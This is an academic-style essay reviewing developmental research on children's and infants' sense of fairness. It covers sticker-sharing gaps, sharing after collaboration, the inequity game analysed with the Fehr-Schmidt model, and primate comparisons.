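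Surian and colleagues argue that changes of this kind don't favour either side. Nativists agree that children learn a great deal about morality. The dispute is over whether children learn it with a mechanism specialised for morality or with a general one that would pick up any regularity. Surian and colleagues compare moral learning to language learning. A child learns Italian or Japanese from the people around her, but many linguists think she can do so only because she already has a universal grammar. Some philosophers and psychologists have proposed a similar universal moral grammar. So far its proponents have worked mainly on judgements of harm, and Surian and colleagues concede that extending it to fairness will take much more work.

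The one published comparison with infants from small-scale societies found marked differences between communities, which counts against a universal expectation of equal shares. An ideal test of innateness would control what infants see from birth. Biologists can do this with chicks, and Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that female chicks with no visual experience may avoid an aggressor more than its victim. Nobody can raise a child that way, so the evidence about human infants will always be more indirect.

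### Moral knowledge or social knowledge

Even if the effects are real and infants don't have to learn them, they might have nothing to do with right and wrong. The most deflationary explanation is simple association, meaning that infants may have been choosing whichever character they connected with something pleasant. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that infants' choices in the hill show shifted easily when the experimenters changed the eye-catching events that went along with the helping and hindering.

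Association could also explain a more recent result. In *'You reap what you sow'*, Geraci (2026) tested 180 infants aged 5, 9 and 14 months, who looked longer when something bad happened to a kind character than when it happened to an unkind one. Geraci interprets this as an early form of the belief that misfortune is a punishment for bad deeds. But an infant who had only learned to associate the unkind character with unpleasant things would also be surprised to see something unpleasant happen to the kind one.

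A richer alternative is that infants track relationships. Thomas, in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, proposes that people have core knowledge of relationships and that even infants sort them into kinds. These include communal sharing, in which people pool what they have; authority ranking, in which one person has authority over another; and equality matching, in which people keep things even. On this account, infants also estimate how strong a relationship is from cues such as whether the two people will meet again and what they owe each other.

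This would account for many of the findings about fairness. An infant expects two identical giraffes to get one duck each because they look like equals. It expects a puppet with too few toys to go round to favour its own group, and a dominant character to get more than a subordinate one. An infant could have all these expectations without thinking that anyone who broke them had done wrong.

Defenders of moral principles reply that infants reason about more than relationships, and merit looks like the hardest case for Thomas. Toddlers expected an experimenter to treat two women differently when one had tidied up and the other had gone on playing, even though both seemed to have the same relationship to the experimenter. None of the three kinds of relationship obviously predicts this difference. Thomas could perhaps answer that doing the work changes what the experimenter owes, but that answer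 brings in desert, which makes the two theories difficult to tell apart.

In *Relationships do not depend on prior knowledge, instead knowledge develops within relationships*, Aydin and Carpendale (2026) argue that infants start with no knowledge of either relationships or principles, and come to understand relationships gradually by taking part in them.

Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, apply a stricter standard for calling anything moral. They review the main kinds of task that nativists rely on, including fairness tasks, and find problems with replication and interpretation in each. They see no clear evidence of a moral core in infancy. In their account, moral insight begins at about 18 to 24 months, when children recognise themselves and distinguish themselves from others. A child who isn't sad can then understand that someone else is, and so feel for them.

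A nativist can reject this standard, because a judge can apply a rule correctly without feeling anything for the people in court. But part of it is hard to reject for impartiality, because an infant who doesn't grasp that she is one person among others can't pass the swap test when she is one of the parties. At most she can be even-handed between others, such as two giraffes. The later date doesn't show that morality is learned, since self-recognition might mature without teaching.

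If infants had a moral concept of fairness, preschoolers should have one too. Research by Meltem Yucel and colleagues, which DeJong describes, casts some doubt on that prediction. They gave 4-year-olds and adults short stories about people who hurt someone or damaged property, people who got less than others, and people who broke a social rule such as a dress code. When asked how serious each violation was, the children rated unfairness more like breaking a social rule than like causing harm.

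Surian and colleagues cite a different paper by Yucel and others (2022) as a sign that preschoolers don't see unfairness as breaking a moral norm, and they ask for more direct tests. They also suspect that people always perceive an unfair division as a kind of harm, automatically and without noticing. That is hard to reconcile with 4-year-olds apparently needing someone to state the harm explicitly, unless automatic perceptions don't affect deliberate ratings.

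The ratings also have a weakness, because they measure how serious a child thinks an act is, which differs from whether the child thinks it is morally wrong. Stealing a crayon is a trivial moral offence, and a child who thinks a missing sticker matters little may still think it wrong. Since Turiel, psychologists have often used another question, which is whether the act would be all right if someone in charge allowed it. One of Surian's team tried this on his small daughter, Sofia, after she complained that her teacher had favourites. He asked whether the teacher wasn't the boss. She thought about it and said that it was still wrong, "Because the other children will feel bad!" Sofia is only one child, and her father is a psychologist, but her reason was about harm, which fits Yucel's finding fairly well.

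### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test would need to separate the three issues within one research programme. To find out whether the effect is real, many laboratories would run the same puppet show for infants aged 4, 9 and 15 months, using lively and lifeless puppets and both 2:0 and 3:1 divisions. They would have to set the rules for excluding infants in advance, because those rules mattered so much at 4 months.

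To learn more about where infants' expectation of equal sharing comes from, researchers could recruit infants from communities that share food in different ways and record how often each infant saw people share. If the expectation appeared at the same age whatever the infants had seen, they would be unlikely to have learned it from examples of sharing. If it closely followed their experience, the case for an innate expectation of equality would be much weaker, though infants might still have some special readiness to learn one.

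The hardest question is whether infants' expectation of fairness is moral, because testing this requires getting infants to expect one thing and approve of another. One way would be to show a distributor being unfair repeatedly, until infants have learned to expect it and stop looking longer when she does it. A bystander then scolds or praises her. Infants would have reason to expect the scolding if they think she ought to share fairly, but not if they only predict how she will divide things. A comparison group would watch someone break an equally regular pattern with no moral content, such as always putting the red toy on the left, to check that infants don't expect a scolding for any unusual act.

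Surian and colleagues suggest comparing how infants react to actions that adults consider obligatory and to actions that adults consider generous but optional. An infant with a sense of obligation should react differently to someone who withholds a fair share than to someone who merely doesn't give a present. They also recommend following the same infants until they can talk. Researchers have already done this for intentions, and found that children who had passed a test of understanding goals at 7 months were better, at 5 years, at judging actions by what the person had meant to do. A similar study of fairness could ask the children at 4 or 5 whether an unequal split would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and check whether their looking times as infants predicted their answers.

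## The gap between what children say is fair and what they do

In most infant experiments on fairness, the infant had nothing to lose. But in 2016 the psychologists Tasimi and Wynn had infants choose between a smaller offer from a character who had behaved well towards somebody else and a larger offer from one who had behaved badly. Infants tended to take the smaller offer, but when the difference was extreme, they took the larger one.

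Older children make a similar choice when the offers are stickers. Cheung, Eng and Buchsbaum, in *Modeling the Costly Rejection of Wrongdoers by Children using a Bayesian Approach*, treat it as a trade between a child's aversion to the wrongdoer and the stickers she gives up by avoiding that person. In its simplest form, suppose the aversion is worth a to her and each sticker is worth v. If the nice person offers n stickers and the wrongdoer offers m, she goes to the nice person when

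a > v(m − n)

A child can therefore refuse one extra sticker and accept ten without changing her mind about who behaved badly.

The infant result needs to be replicated, because Tasimi and Wynn's infants saw something much like the box-opening show, which has replicated poorly. FORRT's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that 62.5 and 50 per cent of infants chose the helper in the experiments by Salvadori and colleagues, and 58 and 57 per cent in those by Rimol and colleagues. A third attempt had a mixed result. Most of these figures are a little above half, so infants may have a weak preference, but one that weak shouldn't make them willing to give up much.

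Wynn, Paul Bloom and several colleagues have argued that early altruism has narrow limits. They accept that infants have a moral sense, but reject the idea, which they trace to Rousseau, that small children are kind to more or less everyone. Toddlers help strangers in laboratories, but those strangers have usually played with them first. When Barragan and Dweck had an adult greet children warmly but not roll a ball back and forth with them, the children helped about half as much. Infants also prefer people who speak their language or share their tastes, and young children put themselves ahead of almost everybody. On this view, much of what people admire in adult morality comes later, from culture and reasoning.

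This argument covers several kinds of favouritism, and not all of them show that a child is unfair. A fair-minded adult would also rather help someone who has been kind than someone who has been cruel. Keeping a toy doesn't show that a child rejects fairness either, since she may not have thought that fairness required her to give it up. To find out whether children fall short of their own standard, researchers have to measure the standard and the behaviour in the same situation.

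### Four stickers

In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) compared what children said was fair with what they did, testing 102 children aged 3 to 8 at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child got four scratch-and-sniff stickers in a favourite colour. The researchers chose four so that even the youngest could see what half was without counting far.

The researchers had 58 of the children make a real choice. The experimenter told them that the stickers were theirs and that they could put any number in an envelope for another child who would visit the museum later. She then showed them an envelope supposedly from an earlier visitor, who could have shared up to four stickers with them, and asked how many that child *should* have shared. The other 44 children only imagined sharing. They said how many of their own stickers they should give, then guessed how many the earlier visitor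 had put in the envelope.

In a second experiment, another 59 children predicted how many stickers they would give if they had the chance. The table shows their average answers; an equal split would be 2.

| Stickers out of four | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Said they should give | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Said the other child should give | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
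| Guessed the other child gave | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| Predicted they would give | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |

Children of 3 and 4 gave away an eighth of their stickers, while others of the same age said the right amount was nearly half. The 7- and 8-year-olds gave an amount that did not differ reliably from half. Most of these comparisons are between different children, but those who made a real choice also said what the other child should give, so Smith and colleagues could compare each child's conduct with that child's own stated standard. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds, 70 per cent gave less than they thought the other child should give, as did 58 per cent of the 5- and 6-year-olds and 24 per cent of the 7- and 8-year-olds.

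These percentages come from small groups. Only 11 of the youngest children made a real choice, and the 70 per cent stands for about seven of them. The families who visit the museum are also mostly white, with college-educated parents. The gap between what children gave and what they said they should give appears to shrink with age, from about 1.3 stickers to 0.3, but a direct test of that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If the gap were the same at every age, differences this large would turn up about one time in nine. It is therefore more certain that the younger children have a gap than that it closes by age 8.

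### Double standards, pessimism and self-control

Smith and colleagues found no reliable difference between the standards children set for themselves and for others. The youngest children said, on average, that they should give 1.76 stickers and that the other child should give 2.40, and neither average was statistically distinguishable from two, which was half. If they had kept their stickers because they thought sharing was a duty only for other people, they would have said that the other child should give half but that they needn't.

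What children said they themselves should give is more convincing evidence of an impartial standard than what they said the other child should give, because it went against their interest. The other child's stickers would have gone to the child answering, so a high answer suited her. The youngest children's answers would have left them with an average of 2.24 stickers when giving and 2.40 when receiving. Both are slightly more than half, but the groups were far too small to tell a slight bias towards themselves from noise. When the youngest children explained what they themselves should give, 90 per cent of the reasons that the researchers could classify appealed to a norm such as being fair or kind. When they explained what the other child should give, only 43 per cent did, and some children just said that they wanted stickers.

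Pessimism about others is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, even though few people want to be the only one who shares and young children see other children hoard things. The 3- and 4-year-olds guessed that the earlier visitor had given them an average of 2.82 stickers, which is reliably more than half. Smith and colleagues concede that this may have been wishful thinking, since the children were guessing how many stickers they were about to get. The result is therefore not a strong test of what children expect when they have nothing to gain, and Smith and colleagues suggest asking about sharing between two other children instead. Such guesses are also easy to change. In *Do social descriptive norms about generosity change children's sharing decisions and beliefs?*, 101 children aged 4 to 10 changed their beliefs about how much others share after learning that others had been generous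 or selfish.

Smith and colleagues found no clear evidence that children who mean to share fail to do so because they lack the self-control to give up the stickers. The researchers gave the children who had made a real choice two tests of their ability to hold back a response. In one, the child had to say "night" when she saw a picture of the sun and "day" when she saw the moon, and in the other she had to obey a bear puppet and ignore a dragon. Children who did well on the sun-and-moon test shared slightly more, but this was because they were older, and the score no longer predicted sharing once the researchers took age into account. Scores on the dragon test were unrelated to sharing, but this is weak evidence because the scores averaged 11 out of 12 and varied little.

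The second experiment was a better test of self-control. If young children planned to be fair and then gave in to temptation, they should have predicted giving half. The 3- and 4-year-olds predicted 0.94 stickers and the 5- and 6-year-olds predicted 1.37, both reliably less than half. Smith and colleagues conclude that the younger children never intended to follow the norm.

That seems right for most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. At every age, children's predictions were a little higher than what other children of that age gave. None of these differences was reliable, but with 18 children in the youngest group and 11 in the oldest, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Taking the averages at face value, 3- and 4-year-olds' predictions fell about two-thirds of the way from what they said they should give to what children their age gave. A last-moment failure of self-control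 might explain some of the rest. Smith and colleagues also point out that a child could keep the stickers by doing nothing, because they were already in front of her. Self-control might matter more if she had to stop herself from grabbing too many from a shared pile.

### A norm that children give little weight

The remaining explanation is that young children give the norm little weight. On this account, the content of the norm stays the same as children grow up, but they give it more weight against their desire for the stickers.

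Smith and colleagues support this with the reasons children gave for their real choices. Reasons based on a norm made up 20 per cent of the classifiable reasons among the youngest children, 47 per cent at ages 5 and 6, and 81 per cent at ages 7 and 8. When the researchers accounted for the kind of reason a child gave, age no longer helped predict how much the child shared. This could mean that older children share more because they think more about fairness.

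Children gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may only describe what each child did. The type of reason predicted the number of stickers almost perfectly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.96, which adds to this concern. A child who has just kept everything can hardly say she wanted things to be equal, and one who has given away half is unlikely to say she wanted all the stickers for herself. Smith and colleagues accept that they can't decisively rule out this possibility, and propose getting children to think about the norm before they share.

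It is also hard to infer weight from behaviour because different changes can lead to the same choice. In the inequality above, a child might start to choose the nice person because a has gone up or because v has gone down. Similarly, an 8-year-old might give away more stickers because fairness matters more to her or because stickers matter less. Smith and colleagues checked for this by asking 25 other children how much they liked the stickers, and found no difference between the ages. But the scale had only three points, and the averages were 3.00, 2.90 and 2.86. Almost every child had chosen the top answer, so the scale couldn't show whether the 4-year-olds liked the stickers more than the 8-year-olds did.

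It is also unclear what children mean when they say they "should" share. *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms* describes these answers as showing some awareness of a norm, or at least knowledge of what others, such as adults, expect and want. A 4-year-old who says "two" may be repeating what her teacher tells her. The experimenter had also told the children that the stickers were theirs, so giving half away was generous, and the researchers counted "I just wanted to be nice" as a norm-based reason alongside "Then it will be equal". Some of the children may have been falling short of a standard of kindness, which is a smaller failing than insisting on a division they know is unfair.

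Concern for reputation might matter as well, since the children shared in full view of the experimenter and older children may care more about what she thinks. Smith and colleagues reply that sharing also increased with age in earlier experiments where children chose in private or the experimenter covered her eyes.

A more direct way to test the weight account is to vary what children must give up to enforce fairness. In *Costly third-party punishment in young children (2015)*, 5- and 6-year-olds could accept or block a proposed division between two absent children. They got nothing from the division themselves, and sometimes had to give something up to block it. The 6-year-olds, but not the 5-year-olds, blocked unfair divisions more often than fair ones. Children blocked less often when they had to give something up, even though they had no share of their own to protect. More recently, McAuliffe,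 Bangayan and colleagues studied 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*. They found that children give something up to stop unfair sharing between two absent peers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fairness is only a tool for getting more.

Children may start following fairness norms before they want to. *Knowing what I should, doing what I want (2012)* reports that 5- and 6-year-olds knew the norms of fairness but preferred not to share. Children of 7 and 8 did follow the norms, but were no happier when they had shared half than when they had shared less. Only the 9- and 10-year-olds felt better after dividing things equally. If that is right, the 7- and 8-year-olds in Boston may have given up their stickers out of obligation.

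Smith and colleagues don't claim that the gap stays closed after age 8, and they cite research in which adults fell short of what they considered fair. School-age children can also endorse a procedure and refuse its result. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* used a game in which one child is offered a split and can reject it, leaving both players with nothing. Almost all the children receiving offers considered a coin toss a fair way to choose between a 5:5 and an 8:2 split. But of the 17 who got the 2 and knew that a toss had decided it, 13 rejected the split.

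### Sharing after working together

In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) found that 3-year-olds usually don't keep more than their share when they have collaborated. If young children simply gave fairness little weight, they should keep more in most situations where sharing leaves them with less.

In the first experiment, pairs of children aged 2 or 3 faced a long board behind a screen, with a rope coming out at each end. Each end of the board held two marbles, which the children could use in a game. They had to pull together to bring the board within reach, and as it moved, one marble rolled across, so that one child got three and the other got one. In the comparison condition, the board was already within reach when they arrived, with the marbles divided 3:1. The child with three marbles gave one to the other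 more often when they had pulled together. On the first trials alone, six pairs shared after pulling together but not when the board was already within reach, and no pair did the reverse.

In the first experiment, the lucky child had watched one of her partner's marbles roll away, so she might just have been giving it back. Hamann and colleagues therefore started the second experiment with all four marbles in a bunch, and added a condition in which the children worked side by side, each pulling a separate rope. The 3-year-olds shared more often after collaborating than after working in parallel or getting a windfall. The 2-year-olds' sharing did not differ across the three conditions.

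The lucky child might still have shared to keep her partner willing to pull the next time. So in the third experiment, pairs of 3-year-olds played a single round, and the researchers used only the results from children who understood that it was the last. The lucky child evened things up in 9 of 12 pairs (75 per cent) after joint work and in 3 of 12 (25 per cent) after parallel work. The experiment was small, but the effect was large and appeared in 3-year-olds three times. *Young children share the spoils after collaboration* (Warneken, Lohse and colleagues, 2011) also reports that young children tend to share equally after working together.

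*National Geographic's Children share when they work together chimps do not* reports that the children loved the marbles and were eager to keep them whenever they had not collaborated. Having less to give up doesn't seem enough to explain why 3-year-olds looked fairer with marbles than with stickers. The lucky child had to give up one marble to even things up, compared with two stickers for an equal split in Boston, but most kept the marble after parallel work, when they also had only one to give up.

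Hamann and colleagues ran a similar test with 12 pairs of chimpanzees, using grapes and a see-saw that could tip a fallen grape to either animal. The lucky chimpanzee let its partner have the grape just as often whether or not the two had worked together. The researchers suggest that humans came to share the results of joint work because people who took too much found it hard to get partners. They call their evidence for this indirect, and the difference between the species doesn't show whether children have to learn to share this way.

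The results do count against a version of the weight account in which each child has a single level of concern for fairness that rises with age, because a 3-year-old's willingness to give something up depends heavily on how she got it. Blake and colleagues suggest that joint effort helps children put aside the wish to stay ahead of others, which amounts to giving the norm more weight. They also suggest that children may see the rewards of joint work as belonging to both of them. A different norm would then apply, because a child who kept three marbles she half owned would be taking from her partner rather than just declining to give away her own.

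How much children share also depends on the recipient. In *Children consider others' need and reputation in costly sharing decisions*, Blakey (2025) told 186 children aged 3 to 9 whether a possible recipient was needy and whether that child had a reputation for sharing. The children gave more than half of their stickers to a needy child who shared, and less than half to a child who was not needy and did not share. Half may therefore be the wrong standard in many cases, since a child who gives one sticker out of four to a child who is well off and stingy might think the recipient deserves that amount.

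Hamann and colleagues' main results concern what children did with the marbles, and don't show whether collaboration changes what children think is fair or how much they care about it. Asking the children what the lucky one *should* do would help to tell these apart. If 3-year-olds who had worked in parallel said that she could keep all three marbles, then collaboration changes what they think is fair. If they said that she should hand one over, but kept all three when they were the lucky one, then collaboration makes them care more about a norm they already had.

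## Two reactions to inequality: getting less and getting more

To tell how much weight a child gives to fairness, researchers have to know what she would give up by being fair, which depends on whether she has the smaller or the larger share. Psychologists use the term disadvantageous inequity aversion for a willingness to give something up to avoid getting less than someone else, and advantageous inequity aversion for a willingness to do so to avoid getting more. In the best-known experiment, the disadvantageous form appears years before the advantageous form, but children also had to give up far more candy to show the advantageous form.

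### A machine with two handles

Blake and McAuliffe designed the inequity game to make children give something up if they wanted to avoid an unequal split. They recruited 178 pairs of children aged 4 to 8 in parks in and around Boston. The children in each pair didn't know each other and sat face to face at a machine with a tray for each child. An adult put candies on the trays. One child, the decider, could then pull a green handle, which tipped the candies into the children's bowls, or a red handle, which tipped them all into a covered bowl so that neither child got any. Because the adult had chosen the split, the decider had no reason to punish the other child for it.

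Every decider got six equal offers of one candy for each child (1-1). About half also got six offers of one candy for themselves and four for the other child (1-4), and the rest got six offers of four for themselves and one for the other child (4-1). The equal offers served as a baseline, since children sometimes refused a candy just because they disliked its colour. The table shows how many children refused the unequal offers more often than the equal ones.

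| Age | Refused 1-4 more often than 1-1 | Refused 4-1 more often than 1-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |
| 5 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| 6 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| 7 | 14 of 14 (100%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 8 | 13 of 14 (93%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Several 8-year-olds turned down all six of the 4-1 offers, at a cost of 24 candies each.

Blake and McAuliffe describe a sudden increase in refusals of 4-1 at age 8. The increase looks more gradual in the table, though the groups are too small to show its shape. They also tested whether more than half of each age group refused unequal offers more often than equal ones. This test is demanding because many children who refused at random would refuse both kinds equally often, so chance alone would put fewer than half of them in the table. Some of the 7-year-olds may therefore have had a real objection to getting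 more, even though the table includes only 8 of 20.

Younger children don't seem to have felt conflicted about taking the four candies. At every age, deciders took longer over 1-4 offers than over equal ones, whether they accepted or refused. Only the 8-year-olds also took longer over 4-1 offers.

### The price of turning down a lead

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula that covers both reactions. If a person gets x and someone else gets y, the outcome is worth this much to the first person:

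U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. If she is behind, she loses α for every unit by which the other person is ahead. If she is ahead, she loses β for every unit of her lead.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β ≤ α, so that people mind being ahead no more than they mind being behind, and that 0 ≤ β < 1. Someone with a β of 0.5 would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the person who has less. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They see no reason for an upper limit on α. They believe some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they leave these people out of the model because including them would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games it covers.

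In the inequity game, pulling the red handle leaves both children with nothing, which is worth 0. Accepting 1-4 is worth 1 − 3α, so a child should refuse it when

1 − 3α < 0, that is, when α > 1/3

Accepting 4-1 is worth 4 − 3β, so she should refuse it when

4 − 3β < 0, that is, when β > 4/3

Because the model limits β to below 1, nobody who fits it would ever turn down an offer in this game that gives them more candies than the other child. Accepting such an offer is worth more than y, the other child's share, so it is always better than getting nothing, whatever the numbers of candies.

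A child who accepts 4-1 may therefore still care a good deal about unfairness. Suppose she minds being ahead exactly as much as being behind, with α and β both at 0.5. Accepting 1-4 is worth −0.5 to her, so she refuses it. Accepting 4-1 is worth 2.5, so she takes the candy. She dislikes both positions equally but won't give up four candies to avoid being ahead, so she looks as if she cares about fairness only when she has less.

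Blake and McAuliffe tried to account for the candy children lose by refusing an offer. They looked at practice trials, in which every decider got one offer of a single candy for themselves and none for the other child (1-0). The 4- to 6-year-olds accepted this offer about as often as an equal one. Since many children of the same ages gave up one candy to refuse 1-4, Blake and McAuliffe conclude that poor self-control can't explain why they accepted a lead. That seems right, but the practice trials don't make the two refusals comparable. Giving up one candy removes a gap of three in the 1-4 case and only one in the 1-0 case. A child should therefore refuse 1-0 only if β is above 1, three times the threshold for α in the 1-4 case.

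In every version of the game, a child who refuses a split that favors her gives up at least one candy for each candy of her lead, because her lead can't be bigger than her own share. To reduce that loss, an experimenter has to let the other child gain something, and then the child who is choosing might pick the equal split out of kindness rather than a dislike of inequality.

The 8-year-olds are harder to explain with the model, because 10 of 13 did something it rules out. A mild dislike of being ahead isn't enough to explain why a child would throw away four candies. The children often mentioned fairness themselves, saying things like "Sometimes I had more and I wanted it to be fair". Perhaps they were following a rule against taking an unfair split, rather than weighing how far ahead they would be against how many candies they would lose. Some may also have wanted to look fair, since their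 parents and other people were watching.

Sympathy is a less likely explanation, since pulling the red handle also takes away the other child's only candy. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* reports an exploratory analysis in which children who felt worse about leaving a peer with less were no more likely to refuse 4-1. But concern for the other person seems to make some difference in older children. In *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, Wang (2025) had 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 respond to offers from other players, and told some of them that the other player lived in extreme poverty. Those children accepted more of the offers that gave them less than the other player, as a sympathetic child would. They also refused more of the offers that gave them more. Wang suggests that altruism plays a role, but refusing left the poor player with nothing,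 so the children may have just felt that it was wrong to take the larger share from someone so poor.

The formula also leaves out concern about inequality between other people. Fehr and Schmidt call their version of inequity aversion "self-centered" because each person compares others' payoffs only with her own. It therefore can't explain why the 6-year-olds gave something up to block an unfair split between two absent children.

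### Three cheaper choices

Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, gave 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 three choices that cost much less. In each one, the child chose between one sweet each and an unequal split with an anonymous partner. The table shows what the Fehr-Schmidt model requires for a child to choose equality, and how often children did so when the partner came from their own playschool, kindergarten or school. (The percentages for younger children in the prosocial game come from adding up the types of children that Fehr and colleagues describe.)

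| Game | Alternative to 1-1 | Choose equality if | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 2-0 | β > 1/2 | 9% | 22% | 45% |
| Prosocial | 1-0 | β > 0 | 64% | 61% | 78% |
| Envy | 1-2 | α > 0 | near chance | near chance | 80% |

In the prosocial and envy games, the child gets one sweet either way, so if children cared only about their own sweets, about half would choose equality by chance. Only the 7- and 8-year-olds chose it reliably more often than that.

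At 7 and 8, 78 per cent of the Swiss children gave up a lead when they lost nothing by it, but only 45 per cent did so when they had to give up a sweet, as one would expect of children who care about equality but give it limited weight. Yet a larger share of Boston 8-year-olds, 77 per cent, refused a lead when they had to give up much more. The two figures measure different things, since the Swiss children made a single anonymous choice and the American ones made several in front of the other child. Even so, the comparison suggests that a child's β isn't fixed across situations. When the partner came from a different school, 12 per cent of the Swiss 7- and 8-year-olds shared.

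Other experiments found the dislike of falling behind at somewhat younger ages. *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children* reports an envy game with 250 children, in which 52 per cent of those around age 3 and 67 per cent of those around age 6 chose equality. In *Exploring disadvantageous inequality aversion in children*, 4-year-olds preferred not to fall behind when they didn't have to give anything up, but they wouldn't make a sacrifice to avoid it. The 6-year-olds were more willing to do so, especially when the other child would otherwise have got many more stickers than they did, rather than one more.

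Children can dislike being ahead before 8, the age at which most children in Boston would throw away four candies rather than have more than another child. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2016) found both kinds of inequity aversion in 6-year-olds. In *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, 3- and 4-year-olds who had worked with a partner objected when they got less and gave something up to make the shares equal when they got more. That fits the earlier finding that 3-year-olds share marbles after pulling ropes together.

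### Spite, rivalry or a norm learned in halves

A child who refuses 1-4 may want the two of them to be equal, or she may just want to stop the other child from winning, since pulling the red handle does both.

In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) tested whether children refuse one candy just because it looks paltry next to four. They removed the other child, as Blake and McAuliffe had proposed. Children still refused some 1-4 offers when nobody was there to get the four candies, but they refused more when a peer was present. They refused 4-1 offers only with a peer present. So part of the early reaction to getting less has nothing to do with other people, while the later reaction to getting more seems to be social.

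McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014), in *Children reject inequity out of spite*, tested whether children refuse unequal offers because they are frustrated with their own share or because they want to take something away from the other child. According to the Yale Daily News, the decider sometimes faced the usual choice, either one Skittle for herself and four for her partner or nothing for both. At other times the partner already had four Skittles, and the decider chose only whether to take one herself. A child who is just upset about her own small share should refuse in both situations. McAuliffe and colleagues found that 4- to 9-year-olds refused more often when this deprived the partner. Adults didn't show this difference, perhaps because they care less about Skittles.

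Frustration can't be the whole explanation, then, but the experiment doesn't show that children are spiteful in the ordinary sense. When the partner already has four candies, refusing turns 1-4 into 0-4, which widens the gap. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting is worth 1 − 3α and refusing is worth −4α, so nobody who dislikes being behind would refuse. A child who wanted only equality would therefore behave like a spiteful one, refusing when that left the partner with nothing and accepting when it didn't. McAuliffe told the newspaper that spite means being willing to make someone else worse off without gaining from it. That definition includes pulling the red handle for the sake of equality.

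Better evidence of rivalry comes from a 2014 report by Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn that young children would give something up to get ahead of another child. According to the Yale Daily News's summary of the results, children of every age tested gave something up to achieve equality, but the wish to put another child in a lower position was stronger in the younger ones. A child who prefers 1-0 to 2-2 can't be seeking equality, because she gives up a candy to avoid it. In the model, giving something up for a lead requires a negative β, and preferring 1-0 to 2-2 requires a β below −1, which means that each candy of lead is worth more to her than an extra candy of her own.

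Fehr and colleagues call children spiteful if they chose whatever left their partner with least in all three games. This group included 22 per cent of the 3- to 6-year-olds and 14 per cent of the 7- and 8-year-olds. But a child who cared only about her own sweets would take 2-0 in the sharing game and choose at random in the other two, which would put her in the spiteful group one time in four. Since 91 per cent of the youngest children took 2-0, chance alone could put about 23 per cent of them there, so the figure for that age is no evidence of spite.

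Blake and McAuliffe prefer another explanation: children who refuse a 1-4 split already have an idea of fairness but apply it only to protect themselves. They propose that children are biased to learn the half of the norm that protects them before they learn the other half. They trace this bias to competition, where a rival's gain can be one's own loss.

The Swiss results favour this explanation over rivalry for the older children. A rivalrous child should choose 1-1 over 1-2 and 1-0 over 1-1, because both choices leave her partner with less. Among the 7- and 8-year-olds, 80 per cent chose 1-1 over 1-2, and 60 per cent chose equality in both games. So three-quarters of the children who chose 1-1 over 1-2 also chose it over 1-0.

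We can conclude very little from the same games about children under 7, because their choices were so close to chance. Sheskin and colleagues' results suggest that rivalry influences younger children. They may also know a fairness norm, as the 3- and 4-year-olds in the Boston museum seemed to when they said they should share nearly half of their stickers. But refusing 1-4 is poor evidence that they are applying it, since a child with no such norm could refuse because she wants to win. A better test would let the same child choose between 1-1 and 1-0 right after she refused 1-4, preferably at 4 or 5, when so few children refuse to get more than the other child in the inequity game.

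*Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality in a task designed for children* reports that adults refuse a 1-4 split less often than children do, even when the rewards are money. If these refusals came only from a fairness norm that strengthens with age, adults should refuse at least as often. Adults may refuse less because rivalry fades, because they dislike waste, or because they mind an unequal split more when someone has chosen it selfishly, as can happen when the other player makes the offer.

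### What bonobos do when a neighbour gets grapes

If other primates object to getting less, the reaction may be older than human norms of fairness. In the first experiment, capuchin monkeys traded a rock to a person for cucumber, and refused more often when the monkey next to them got a grape. But they also refused when the person put the grape in an empty room, and some later experiments failed to find the effect. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent meta-analysis of 18 species that found no evidence of inequity aversion, and reports two new experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo.

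In the first experiment, a person gave a bonobo a plastic tube and took it back in exchange for food. The bonobo's partner went first and got either a grape or the same food the bonobo would get, which was carrot or apple. Refusals were rare, at 57 in 1,138 trials. To get more data, Radovanović and colleagues added results from an earlier experiment with the same design, for a total of nine animals. The odds that a bonobo would hand back the tube were about three times as high when its partner got the same food as when its partner got a grape.

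The second experiment tested whether the apes were reacting to the person handing out the food. In an earlier study, chimpanzees had refused food more often from a human than from a machine, whether or not another chimpanzee was there to get the better share. This suggests they were disappointed in the human. The bonobos, by contrast, refused most when a machine gave better food to a partner. They showed no similar reaction to the partner when a human gave out the food, which is strange because a human had also done so in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Each bonobo met only one kind of distributor, so the result with the machine comes from three animals.

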